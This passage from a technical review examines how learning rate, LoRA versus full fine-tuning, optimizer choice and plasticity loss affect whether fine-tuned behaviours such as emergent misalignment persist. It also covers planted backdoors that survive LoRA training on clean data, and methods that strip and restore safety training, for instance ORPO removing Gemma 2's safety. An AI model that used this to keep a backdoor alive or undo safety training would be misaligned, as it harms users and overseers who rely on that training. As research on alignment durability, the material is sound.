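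OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so the GPT-4o experiment used a lower learning rate instead, at 3% of the default. This shrank the misalignment gap between the insecure and secure versions by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, while keeping 97.7% of the task performance. The experiment tested only one reduced rate.

These results are strong evidence that the narrow task requires less training than the broad misalignment. They are weaker evidence about where the misalignment comes from, because a low learning rate might stop fine-tuning from creating a new tendency, or it might leave an existing persona too weak to show.

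They also seem to conflict with *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, which found that the schedule made little difference among runs with a similar training loss. But GPT-4o at the low rate may have stopped at a higher loss, since a model can reach nearly its full task score while its training loss is still falling.

Longer training can also overcome a protection that works in a short run. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 internal features that control misalignment in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice, with a penalty for moving those features in the harmful direction. After one pass through the data, 40% of answers were misaligned without the penalty. With a very strong penalty, 2.8% were misaligned, but 12% were incoherent. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties,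 reaching about 32% in one model after two passes.

The misalignment returned under constant suppression, but the model was training on bad advice the whole time, so this was not snap-back. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, which means that the 20 features remained suppressed and the misalignment used others. Penalizing a larger set of 100 features kept misalignment lower. Continued pressure from the training data, together with more than one way to satisfy it, is enough to explain the return without a deep disposition.

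The learning rate schedule also changed, from a linear decay from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero in the single-pass runs to a constant 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ in the longer runs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the constant rate, half the earlier peak, so that the learning rates summed over the first pass would be the same under both schedules. The second pass then adds the same amount again without any decay. The difference between the single-pass results and the 32% could therefore reflect the longer training, the different schedule, or both. The rise from one pass to the next within the constant-rate runs is not confounded by the schedule change, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu say that their conclusion does not depend on that change.

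### Effects that remain when the settings change

A pattern that is an artifact of one learning rate should disappear at others. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, checked this for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry answers that included no separate reasoning. Under the standard recipe, three of the four stopped producing any valid reasoning on chemistry questions, even as their answers improved.

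The models had not necessarily lost the ability to reason. On mathematics problems, one of them, Qwen3-8B, still produced valid reasoning 60% of the time. Its answers were correct in 98% of those cases, compared with 80% overall.

Twist and colleagues then repeated the standard training at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. Lower learning rates generally delayed the loss of reasoning and made it milder, but the models also learned less chemistry. Qwen3-8B's reasoning on chemistry questions collapsed quickly at all three rates.

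This is good evidence that the collapse is not peculiar to one setting, but weaker evidence about the exact effect of the learning rate, because the rates span only a factor of four and each model had one run per rate. When the researchers excluded the empty reasoning section of each example from the loss, most of the models kept much more of their reasoning. Training on the empty sections had taught the models to leave reasoning out, and the learning rate set how quickly they learned to do so.

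The optimizer state was not the cause either in the one experiment here that tested whether resetting it would help a damaged model recover. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained small models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of fact each stored per parameter. Most weights in these models could take only three values. At a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, models with about 25 million parameters reached roughly 0.34 bits per parameter. When they continued training at fixed rates between 1 and 2 × 10⁻⁴, all eight runs collapsed.

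They then returned three collapsed models to the original learning rate for 250 passes through the data. The models averaged only 0.13 to 0.16 bits near the end, whereas a new model reached 0.27 bits in the same time. Resetting Adam's state made no difference, whether the reset covered the whole model, only its input and output layers, or only the layers between. The results differed no more than those of two identical runs without a reset, so whatever prevented recovery was in the weights.

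But this test could not have detected the short burst in the example above. Paudel and Sheshappanavar used β₂ = 0.95, so the second average mostly reflected the last 20 steps, and a single pass over more than a million biographies takes far longer than that. Any outdated state would have disappeared almost immediately, even without a reset. The result therefore rules out optimizer state as the cause of a lasting failure in models of this size, but not as the cause of a fast change in the first few dozen steps.

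The schedule, by contrast, had a large effect. The usual cosine schedule kept the rate in the dangerous range for about 230 passes. Holding the peak rate and lowering it only in the last tenth of training reduced this to about 23 passes and raised the capacity of the 25-million-parameter models by a factor of 2.7. Lowering the rate below 3 × 10⁻⁴, with no change in the data, also produced an immediate jump from about 0.34 bits to between 0.40 and 0.49 within ten passes, before the slower decline began. A team that lowered the rate at the start of a new phase could mistake such a jump for the return of something the model had lost.

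Even the collapse was narrower than the capacity score suggests, because the collapsed models predicted names, cities and years about as well as before. All the added error was in the month of birth, which the models had never learned to predict and now got wrong with extreme confidence.

Two other experiments suggest that optimizer state matters less over longer training. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after it has memorized its training data. The researchers combined weights from two training runs, then continued training with either a reset optimizer or the optimizer state from one of the runs. The weights largely determined the outcome, and the choice of optimizer state had a secondary effect.

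*Same Function, Different Trajectory* altered a 31-million-parameter model's weights in a way that left its outputs practically unchanged, but the old Adam averages no longer matched the weights. After further training, models with the mismatched averages did as well as models with averages converted to fit the new weights.

### Why no single rate is safe

The effect of a given learning rate varies too much for a shared low rate to make experiments comparable. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) measured retention, the share of a model's originally correct answers that are still correct after it learns something new. They fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,024 examples of a new task, C-STANCE, at five learning rates, with 64 steps and two seeds per rate.

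| Learning rate | Change in accuracy on the new task (points) | Retention on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | +12.0 | 97% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | +3.3 | 95% |
| 10⁻⁶ | +10.5 | 90% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.7 | 82% |
| 10⁻⁵ | −2.1 | 33% |

The lowest rate was best on both measures here, so the extra forgetting at higher rates did not come with more learning. The low gain at 3 × 10⁻⁷ is very uncertain, with a standard error of 5 points. At 10⁻⁵, the model lost two-thirds of its correct answers and also got slightly worse at the new task.

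In another experiment by Cho and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained about 28 points on the same task at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and lost an average of only 4.3 points on other tasks. The two experiments may have differed in more than model size. But in a further 36 runs on only 256 examples each, 10⁻⁵ reduced accuracy on the new task for all three models and both tasks. Performance on other tasks also depended on the new task. At 10⁻⁶, one model improved by about six points on a set of arithmetic problems after medical training and by about one point after training on C-STANCE.

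In one set of runs, average accuracy barely changed even though 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that forgetting becomes catastrophic above a critical learning rate, and that most of the loss is in tasks where the model writes an answer. With suitable settings, models made similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. The main findings also held for a 14-billion-parameter model. Tests of persistence usually rely on written answers, so this loss can affect their results.

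*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that lower learning rates preserved more of the original model's abilities even when fine-tuning at each rate continued until the model overfit. Low rates are therefore unlikely to preserve abilities only because training stops too soon. High rates did more harm after very long pretraining.

Using the same learning rate for two models therefore does not test them equally. If the rate is below the critical value for one model and above it for the other, the behavior would persist in the first and vanish from the second, even if it were equally well established in both.

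## Low-rank adapters, full fine-tuning and the choice of optimizer

A learning rate also means different things in LoRA and in full fine-tuning, because it moves different numbers. Full fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W directly. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

new weights = W + (α/r)BA.

If W is an m × n matrix, B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is the rank. Alpha (α) is a constant the researcher chooses. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and r is 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter has no effect until the first step.

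### Deleting an adapter

LoRA never changes the base weights W, so a team that stores the adapter separately can delete it and get the old model back exactly, without any training. This works whether the adapter created a behavior or brought out a latent one, so it isn't evidence for either.

Many teams instead merge the adapter by computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result as ordinary weights. A merged model returns to its old behavior only if someone subtracts the adapter or trains the model further, and only the second case is relevant to snap-back.

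LoRA leaves W intact, which also limits what an experiment can show about erasure. W still contains everything pretraining stored, so the adapter only masks whatever the model seems to have forgotten.

Weight decay can produce a weak version of the same reversal during LoRA training, because shrinking B and A pulls the model back toward its original weights. In full fine-tuning, weight decay pulls the weights toward zero instead. The reversal is small in short LoRA runs. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a decay strength of 0.1, weight decay shrinks BA by about 2% in 1,000 steps.

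### What alpha and rank do to a step

Standard LoRA multiplies BA by alpha/r, where r is the rank. An adapter with rank 1 and an alpha of 256 therefore multiplies BA by 256, and one with rank 32 and an alpha of 64 multiplies it by 2. Rank-stabilized LoRA divides alpha by √r instead, which leaves the first multiplier at 256 and raises the second to 64/√32, or about 11.3.

These multipliers exaggerate the difference in early training. On Adam's first step, every entry of B moves by about one learning rate, while A stays still because the zeros in B block its gradient. For a single training example, the r columns of B all push the output the same way, so on average

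first change in output ∝ learning rate × (α/r) × r = learning rate × α.

At the same learning rate, the rank-1 adapter moves the output four times as far as the rank-32 adapter, not 128 times. In the rank-stabilized variant, the change in output is proportional to α√r, which is 256 for rank 1 and 362 for rank 32, so the rank-32 adapter moves it farther.

A LoRA learning rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rank, alpha and scaling convention. Rao and colleagues used much higher learning rates for LoRA than Huang and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, but Rao's model did not necessarily change proportionally more.

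### Learning less and forgetting less

The common belief that LoRA protects earlier abilities comes in large part from Biderman, Portes and colleagues' *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, and measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science.

After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems, and the best LoRA model, with rank 256, solved 22.4%. On the three older tests, the LoRA model averaged 61.7% and the fully fine-tuned model 54.5%. The gap on these older tests was much smaller after 16 passes through a set of mathematics questions, with the rank-256 model averaging 56.7% and the fully fine-tuned model 55.9%. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA tended to offer the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code,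 and full fine-tuning the better one for mathematics.

Biderman and colleagues also found that LoRA models kept a wider range of solutions to the same programming problem than fully fine-tuned models did. In Huang and colleagues' theory, a model with narrower outputs reverses faster, so a fully fine-tuned model might snap back sooner simply because its answers had become more uniform. This is a conjecture, since Biderman and colleagues did not test reversal.

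The main weakness of the comparison is that Biderman and colleagues tried many learning rates for each method but kept only the one at which that method learned best. That rate may not be the one at which the method best retains old abilities.

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained GPT-2-small (about 123 million parameters) and fine-tuned it on mathematics, general instructions or code. They ran each method at several learning rates, saved checkpoints during training, and plotted the checkpoints from every rate by their loss on the new task and their loss on pretraining text. A method's frontier consists of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint of that method beats on both measures.

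When full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining, it produced, for every LoRA checkpoint, a checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. LoRA's tradeoff between learning and forgetting generally improved as rank increased from 4 to 128. The result held when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics, this time measuring accuracy on general tests and mathematics problems. Each method was tried at four learning rates on Llama-2-7B, and on the GPT-2 mathematics task LoRA was tried at five and full fine-tuning at four, so the result did not come from giving full fine-tuning more attempts.

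Liu and colleagues argue that the two studies are compatible. When they kept only the learning rate at which each method learned most, they reproduced the earlier result that LoRA learned less and forgot less. But full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate. Because the two methods learn different amounts at their best rates, comparing them there does not show which one forgets less for the same amount of learning.

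A behavior that survives LoRA counter-training but not full fine-tuning may seem persistent only because the LoRA training changed the model less. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might have preserved the behavior just as well.

### Matching the pretraining optimizer

Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 twice, once with AdamW and once with Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes each step about equally large in every direction. They then fine-tuned both models with each optimizer. On all three tasks, each model had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting when it was fine-tuned with the same optimizer used to pretrain it. Models fine-tuned with plain gradient descent learned the tasks reasonably well but forgot much more for the same amount of learning.

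Their explanation starts from the numbers that flow into each layer. For a small change ΔW in a layer's weights, they approximate the damage to old abilities as

forgetting ≈ ½ × average of |ΔW x|²,

where x is the layer's input on pretraining text. A change does little harm if it hardly alters the layer's output on that text. In models pretrained with AdamW, these inputs are sparser, which means that a few large values make up more of the total. Adam-like optimizers limit the size of each individual entry of the update, and this suits sparse inputs.

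For example, suppose two inputs each have 100 values and a Euclidean length of 1. The sparse input has a single 1 and the rest zeros, while every value in the spread-out input is 0.1. If no entry of ΔW exceeds 0.01 in magnitude, the update can change an output value by at most 0.01 on the sparse input but by up to 0.1 on the spread-out one. Muon instead limits the length of the output change for any input of a given length, so its limit is the same for both inputs.

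The theorem based on this idea needs strong assumptions about the inputs, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their experiments used small models. They could test only half of the matching effect at 7 billion parameters because they lacked a suitable open model pretrained with Muon. The GPT-2 results are still good evidence because they controlled both stages of training in those experiments.

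This confounds comparisons between models. If a team fine-tunes two models with AdamW and one of them was pretrained with Muon, that one may lose more of its earlier behavior for the same amount of new learning. The team could then wrongly conclude that that model's dispositions were shallower.

The optimizer can also affect what a model learns from the same data. Liu and colleagues trained models on text in which they had shuffled the words of about half the passages, so that the models could learn those passages only by memorizing them. Models trained with Muon correctly reproduced the next token in 65% of tests on shuffled text, compared with 56% for AdamW, but did slightly worse on ordinary text (89% against 90%). If optimizers differ in this way during fine-tuning on bad advice, one might produce more memorized answers and another more of a general tendency. The persistence of the two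 models' behavior would then not be comparable, because the models would have learned different behaviors.

### Comparisons that favor LoRA

Some recent experiments still find that LoRA forgets far less than full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) describes training BERT, an older language model used for classification, on four tasks one after another. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks, and LoRA lost 0.6. But the LoRA models finished with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%.

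These figures imply that just after training on each task, the fully fine-tuned models averaged about 79% and the LoRA models about 60%. Always giving each task's more common answer would also score about 60%, so the LoRA models may have learned almost nothing that they could later forget. The likely reason is that the learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, was too low for LoRA. The lowest LoRA rate that Liu and colleagues tried on GPT-2, a model of similar size, was 25 times higher.

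A longer run with six tasks supports this suspicion. LoRA's average forgetting was still only 5.6 points, but accuracy on one task fell by about 36 points. The correct answer to about 68% of that task's questions is "yes", so a model that switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would also lose about 36 points.

Pandey also froze different parts of BERT. Forgetting was 13.2 points with 93% of the parameters frozen, 5.2 with 95% frozen, and 3.1 with only the final classifier trained. This suggests that the low forgetting comes from freezing most of the model rather than from low rank as such. But a mostly frozen model may also learn less, so these results don't show whether freezing protects what the model already knew or only limits what it learns.

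*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, October 2026) reports a much better-controlled comparison. Li, Lu and Liu compared LoRA with five related methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, chose the learning rate separately for each method, and ran each setting with three random seeds. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on general wiki text.

The methods usually scored about the same on the new tasks but differed in how much forgetting they caused. LoRA caused the least in six of eight settings. The clearest contrast was with PiSSA, which uses the same formula as LoRA but initializes B and A with the strongest components of W and removes those components from the frozen part. Deleting a PiSSA adapter therefore does not restore the original model. After training on code, Llama's loss on general text rose by 0.011 with LoRA and by 0.043 with PiSSA.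 PiSSA scored higher than LoRA on one programming test (40.5% against 37.0%) and slightly lower on another.

Adapters therefore differ even after careful tuning, but LoRA's advantage did not hold in every setting. For mathematics on Qwen at the smallest adapter size, tuning for accuracy led to a high learning rate for LoRA, and the model then forgot more with LoRA than with any of the other five methods. The comparison does not include full fine-tuning, so it is compatible with the frontiers that Liu and colleagues found.

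Li and colleagues also reviewed 64 papers that introduced adapter methods. Only seven clearly documented using separate validation data to choose among at least three learning rates for both the new method and its main baseline. Many published differences between adapters may therefore come from differences in tuning.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for differences between the weights that the two methods produce. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. The directions are called singular vectors and the strengths are called singular values.

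In LoRA models, some of the strongest directions in a weight matrix were nearly at right angles to every direction in the original matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never produced such strong new directions, because it mostly made small adjustments to existing ones. When the researchers weakened the intruders after training, the models recovered much of their fit to pretraining text and lost little performance on the new task. Similarly, when Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction of a fine-tuning change, the model recovered old facts.

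LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of these experiments, even when both methods fit the new task equally well. But with other choices of alpha and learning rate, LoRA forgot more at nearly the same accuracy. LoRA models also accumulated intruder dimensions when they learned several tasks in a row, and they tended to forget earlier tasks more.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a rule for when an intruder appears. They imagine multiplying a trained adapter by a number s, so that s = 1 is the adapter as trained. An intruder emerges in a layer when s exceeds

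s* = θ / ((α/r) × strength of BA),

where the strength of BA is its largest singular value and θ depends only on the singular values of W. With invented values of θ = 10, a strength of 4 and α/r = 2, the critical value is 10/8 = 1.25. The adapter as trained is just below the threshold, and raising alpha by more than a quarter would put it above.

The rule also explains why full fine-tuning avoids intruders. A change of total size 1 has a strength of 1 if it all lies in one direction, but only 0.1 in each direction if it is spread evenly over 100. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over many directions, so the strength in each one stays far below the threshold in every layer.

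In tests on 18 adapters for seven models, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of layers. This is limited evidence for the rule, because giving every layer its adapter's median threshold would have worked in 83%, though only after measuring the thresholds. Stronger evidence is that, given one layer with an intruder and one without, the rule ranked them correctly about 89% of the time.

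Forgetting increased sharply near the threshold. Xie and Alanwar measured it with perplexity, which is higher when a model is more uncertain about ordinary text. Llama-3.1-8B with a rank-256 mathematics adapter had a perplexity of 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at twice that strength and 15,562 at four times that strength. OLMo-2 with a rank-16 adapter stayed at 7.5 even at four times the trained strength.

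With rank-256 adapters, intruder dimensions appeared in 91% of Mistral's layers and in none of OLMo-2's. The same LoRA recipe could therefore leave earlier behavior nearly untouched in one model and badly damage it in another, because the singular values of their weights differ.

### How well the old behavior was established

LoRA's protection may also depend on how far the earlier learning had gone. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a small two-layer network that learns one task with ordinary training and then another with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The model is simple enough for equations to predict the error on both tasks at every point in training.

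Early in training on the first task, each of the network's hidden units responds to a mixture of features. Later, each unit specializes and responds mostly to one. LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning if the second task began before the units had specialized, but if it began afterward, LoRA reused the specialized units and caused just as much. Freezing the units that mattered most to the first task still reduced forgetting, so the direction of an update matters as well as its rank.

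Higher ranks also caused more forgetting in this model, while the benefit for the new task leveled off once the rank reached the number of features in that task. Liu and colleagues found that a higher rank improved this trade-off, but they chose the best checkpoints from many learning rates, whereas Marchetta and colleagues compared ranks after a fixed amount of training.

The theory gives a reason not to assume that LoRA always protects what a model already knows. It does not establish where a given disposition in a language model falls between the two cases, and Marchetta and colleagues caution against applying its numbers to large networks.

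### Planted behavior that LoRA leaves in place

Preserving earlier behavior is a disadvantage when that behavior is harmful. Researchers have repeatedly found that full fine-tuning on clean data partly removes a backdoor, while LoRA often leaves it in place. The usual explanation is that a low-rank update has too little capacity to remove the backdoor, but Luong and Chen argue in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) that the update's strength and direction matter more.

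Clean data does not contain the trigger, so training on it can override the trigger's effect only by strengthening the correct response. In the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that Luong and Chen examined, LoRA's updates were too weak to do this, with a largest singular value far below that of the pretrained weights.

The updates also pointed in unhelpful directions. The models already did the task fairly well before fine-tuning, so the clean data provided little training signal to strengthen the correct response. The updates still overlapped somewhat with the strongest pretrained directions, which the trigger may also use. Scaling up such an update could therefore strengthen the response to the trigger along with the correct one. Luong and Chen measured overlap with the pretrained directions in general, so the role of the trigger's own directions is less certain.

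LoRA updates can be too weak to remove the planted behavior here yet strong enough to create intruders in Mistral because the models, tasks and standards for strength were different. An intruder only has to stand out from the existing directions, whereas removing a planted behavior means overcoming it. Weak LoRA updates are therefore a plausible reason for a behavior to survive one particular round of counter-training, though the claim that LoRA makes weak updates does not hold in general.

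### Rank and emergent misalignment

If LoRA limits what a model can newly learn, it might push the model to reuse what it already has. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a post from the research group FAR.AI, Cundy (2025) tested the hypothesis that an adapter has too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it amplifies a latent misaligned persona that prefers such code. Misalignment should then peak at intermediate ranks, because an adapter with a very low rank could learn hardly anything and one with a very high rank would have room for the narrow skill.

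Cundy fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds each. The loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as rank increased. Average misalignment rose until a rank of about 50 and then fell, as the hypothesis predicted.

The evidence is weak, as Cundy acknowledges. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and two questions accounted for most of the effect. Above rank 192, the experiment compressed the model's weights to 4 bits to save memory, so part of the decline at high ranks could come from compression. Misalignment also remained significant at the highest ranks, which the hypothesis does not explain.

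Cundy's experiment did not include full fine-tuning, but Huang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with it, so the effect doesn't require a low-rank constraint. Rank also changes the size of early steps unless the researcher adjusts alpha and the learning rate, and Cundy does not report how these varied. A peak at one learning rate might move or disappear at another. The experiment does not establish whether rank helps determine if the model learns a persona or a narrow skill, or only affects how strongly training changes the model.

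### Training objectives and repeated reversal

Methods also differ in their training objectives. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, Findings of ACL 2026) compared six methods for making safety-trained models unsafe and then safe again. Four train adapters to imitate example answers. The other two, DPO and ORPO, train the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and ORPO also trains it to imitate the preferred one.

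ORPO was the most effective at removing safety, while DPO was generally the most effective at restoring it, though it somewhat reduced the model's other abilities. Google's Gemma 2 resisted every method except ORPO, which uses a different objective from the four imitation methods. A team that tested only those four would have concluded that Gemma 2's safety training was very durable.

Restoration also depended on how the model had lost its safety, since the same realignment method could work well after one kind of misalignment and poorly after another. Some attempts to realign versions of Gemma 2 that had resisted misalignment made them less safe. The speed of a return therefore depends partly on both the misalignment method and the realignment method, so testing one pair does not show how strongly a model retains the original behavior.

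Zhang and colleagues then alternated between misalignment and realignment for five rounds on Llama 3.1, using ORPO each time. Both gradually became less effective. This suggests that each round changed the model in a lasting way, because switching between two stored dispositions should have produced similar results each round. However, the model's other abilities also declined modestly, so general damage could account for part of the trend.

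### Fair comparisons of durability

A fair comparison between methods must start with the same behavior at the same strength. Matching the misalignment rate is a minimum, since one method may have produced narrower answers or more memorization than another. The researcher must then vary the learning rate of counter-training separately for each method and plot how much of the behavior survives against how well the model has learned the new data. If the behavior survives longer under LoRA at equal learning, LoRA preserves it better, but if it survives longer only at an equal number of steps, LoRA may just be slower. Marchetta and colleagues compare forgetting at equal learning in this way, and Liu and colleagues plot frontiers that serve the same purpose, but neither team studied a disposition such as emergent misalignment.

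The methods used to produce and remove the behavior also matter. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning produces weight changes with a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter. A new rank-16 adapter cannot cancel such a change exactly, because it can act in only 16 directions. By contrast, further training of the adapter that produced a behavior can in principle bring BA back to zero. If a team creates one behavior with LoRA and another with full fine-tuning, then counter-trains both models with LoRA, more of the behavior from full fine-tuning may remain for this reason alone. Testing each method of producing the behavior with each method of removing it would reveal the effect.

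Even with these precautions, comparing methods shows only how the methods differ. Evidence about origin still requires a control behavior, trained in a copy of the same pretrained model with the same rank, alpha, optimizer and learning rate. LoRA's weak updates or a mismatched optimizer would then affect both behaviors, so they would be less likely to explain a difference in persistence. Repeating the comparison with full fine-tuning would show whether the difference depends on the adapter.

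## Lost plasticity and heavily pretrained models

Counter-training can also fail because a network has become slow to learn anything. This loss of plasticity is separate from catastrophic forgetting. A network with this problem is slow to give up a harmful behavior, but it would be just as slow to learn an unrelated skill, such as Vietnamese. A team that tested only the harmful behavior could mistake this general slowness for an entrenched disposition.

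Long pretraining can also produce the opposite error. If it makes a model unusually sensitive to every update, a fine-tuned behavior will disappear quickly, and the team may mistake this for a strong pull toward an earlier disposition.

### How a network stops learning

Psychologists described the problem around 2000. In the best-known demonstration, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained image classifiers on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

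Networks can lose plasticity even when the task doesn't change. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million training steps on a floor that never changed, and then its performance collapsed. Most of its network's units had become inactive. Randomly resetting a tiny share of the least-used units during training largely prevented the decline.

Inactive units are the simplest cause of plasticity loss. A common kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. If its input is negative on every example, its gradient is also zero, so training can't adjust the weights that feed it. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a less obvious fault in units whose inputs are always positive. Such a unit copies its input, so the network can represent fewer complicated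 functions.

Growing weights can slow learning even when every unit is active. If a normalization step rescales a layer's output to a standard size, doubling all of the layer's weights changes nothing in the output, and only the direction of the weights matters. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, therefore define an effective learning rate. For steps of fixed length, which Adam's roughly are,

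effective learning rate = learning rate / norm of the weights,

where the norm is the length of the layer's weights taken as one vector. Suppose the norm is 10 and each step has length 0.1, so a step changes the weights by 1%. If the norm grows to 20, the same step changes them by 0.5%, and turning them in a new direction takes about twice as many steps. With plain gradient descent, doubling the norm also halves the gradient, so the relative change falls to a quarter.

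Counter-training that once took 100 steps would now take about 200, whether the target was harmful advice or a style of punctuation, because the calculation doesn't depend on the content of the training data. If the team stopped at 100 steps, some of the behavior would remain.

In the same work, Lyle and colleagues trained a network to memorize random labels for images and changed the labels 500 times. Its weights grew, and it did worse on later sets of labels. When they shrank the weights back to their original norm after each set, which left the outputs unchanged, the network kept learning as well as a new one. The growth therefore helped cause the slowdown in that network. Language models usually normalize the input to each block of layers rather than its output, so weight growth in one layer need not slow their learning by the same factor.

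A third mechanism involves curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, found that networks lost plasticity as the loss became flat in more and more directions. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) describes a network that had many curved directions at its 50th task and only a few by its 300th.

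These mechanisms can operate separately, so fixing one may leave the others in place. Dohare and colleagues found that normalization made plasticity loss worse, while *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* reports that normalization combined with weight decay was highly effective against it. The effective learning rate may explain the difference. Normalization helps inactive units recover, but it also causes the effective learning rate to fall as weights grow, which slows learning unless something like weight decay limits the growth.

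*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) found that networks that had lost plasticity learned new targets more slowly but did not plateau at a worse result. Persistence caused by lost plasticity should therefore fade with enough counter-training.

### The Vietnamese probe

In 2024, Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of language models too expensive. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports such a study on eight GPT-style models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors.

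Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then started again with English. After each cycle, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which is unrelated to the other eight languages. They measured the copy's loss on unseen Vietnamese text every 95 steps and used the area under the loss curve as its score, so models that learned faster scored lower. They discarded the copy and continued training the original, which never saw Vietnamese.

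They also reset the optimizer at the start of every task, so outdated Adam averages could not explain a slowdown.

All eight models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The larger ones first got better, presumably because knowing other languages helped. The 314-million-parameter model's score improved by more than 1.5% before deteriorating. To locate the turning point more precisely, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues added probes within cycles, smoothed the results and treated the best score as the onset of plasticity loss.

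| Non-embedding parameters | Onset (number of tasks) | Training tokens by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion |

They fitted these points with a power law,

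onset in tasks = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × parameters^0.83.

Under this law, doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. Growth is therefore sublinear, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that size alone will not prevent plasticity loss. However, the exponent has a standard error of 0.10 and is only 1.7 standard errors below 1, so the eight data points do not rule out an onset that grows in proportion to size.

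The onset is also when lost plasticity begins to outweigh the benefit of knowing other languages. Plasticity may have been falling before then, and a model just past its onset may still learn Vietnamese faster than it did after the first cycle.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained the three models of 5, 12 and 27 million parameters on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models lost plasticity too, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause, if they were a cause at all. The decline was slower in the 27-million-parameter model, whose score took 475 billion tokens to become worse than on the first probe, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated.

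None of the usual mechanisms accounted for the results. The weights of the 106-million-parameter model shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, after its learning had started to deteriorate, and those of the 53-million-parameter model grew while its learning was still improving. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units became nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, had no such buildup of inactive units after the fifth cycle. Some attention heads (the components that select which earlier tokens to use) came to spread their attention almost uniformly or fix it on very few tokens, but these changes were not consistently linked to the onset of plasticity loss. So although weight growth is a clear example of how plasticity can be lost, it is not an established cause in language models.

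### Whether disposition studies are long enough for this to matter

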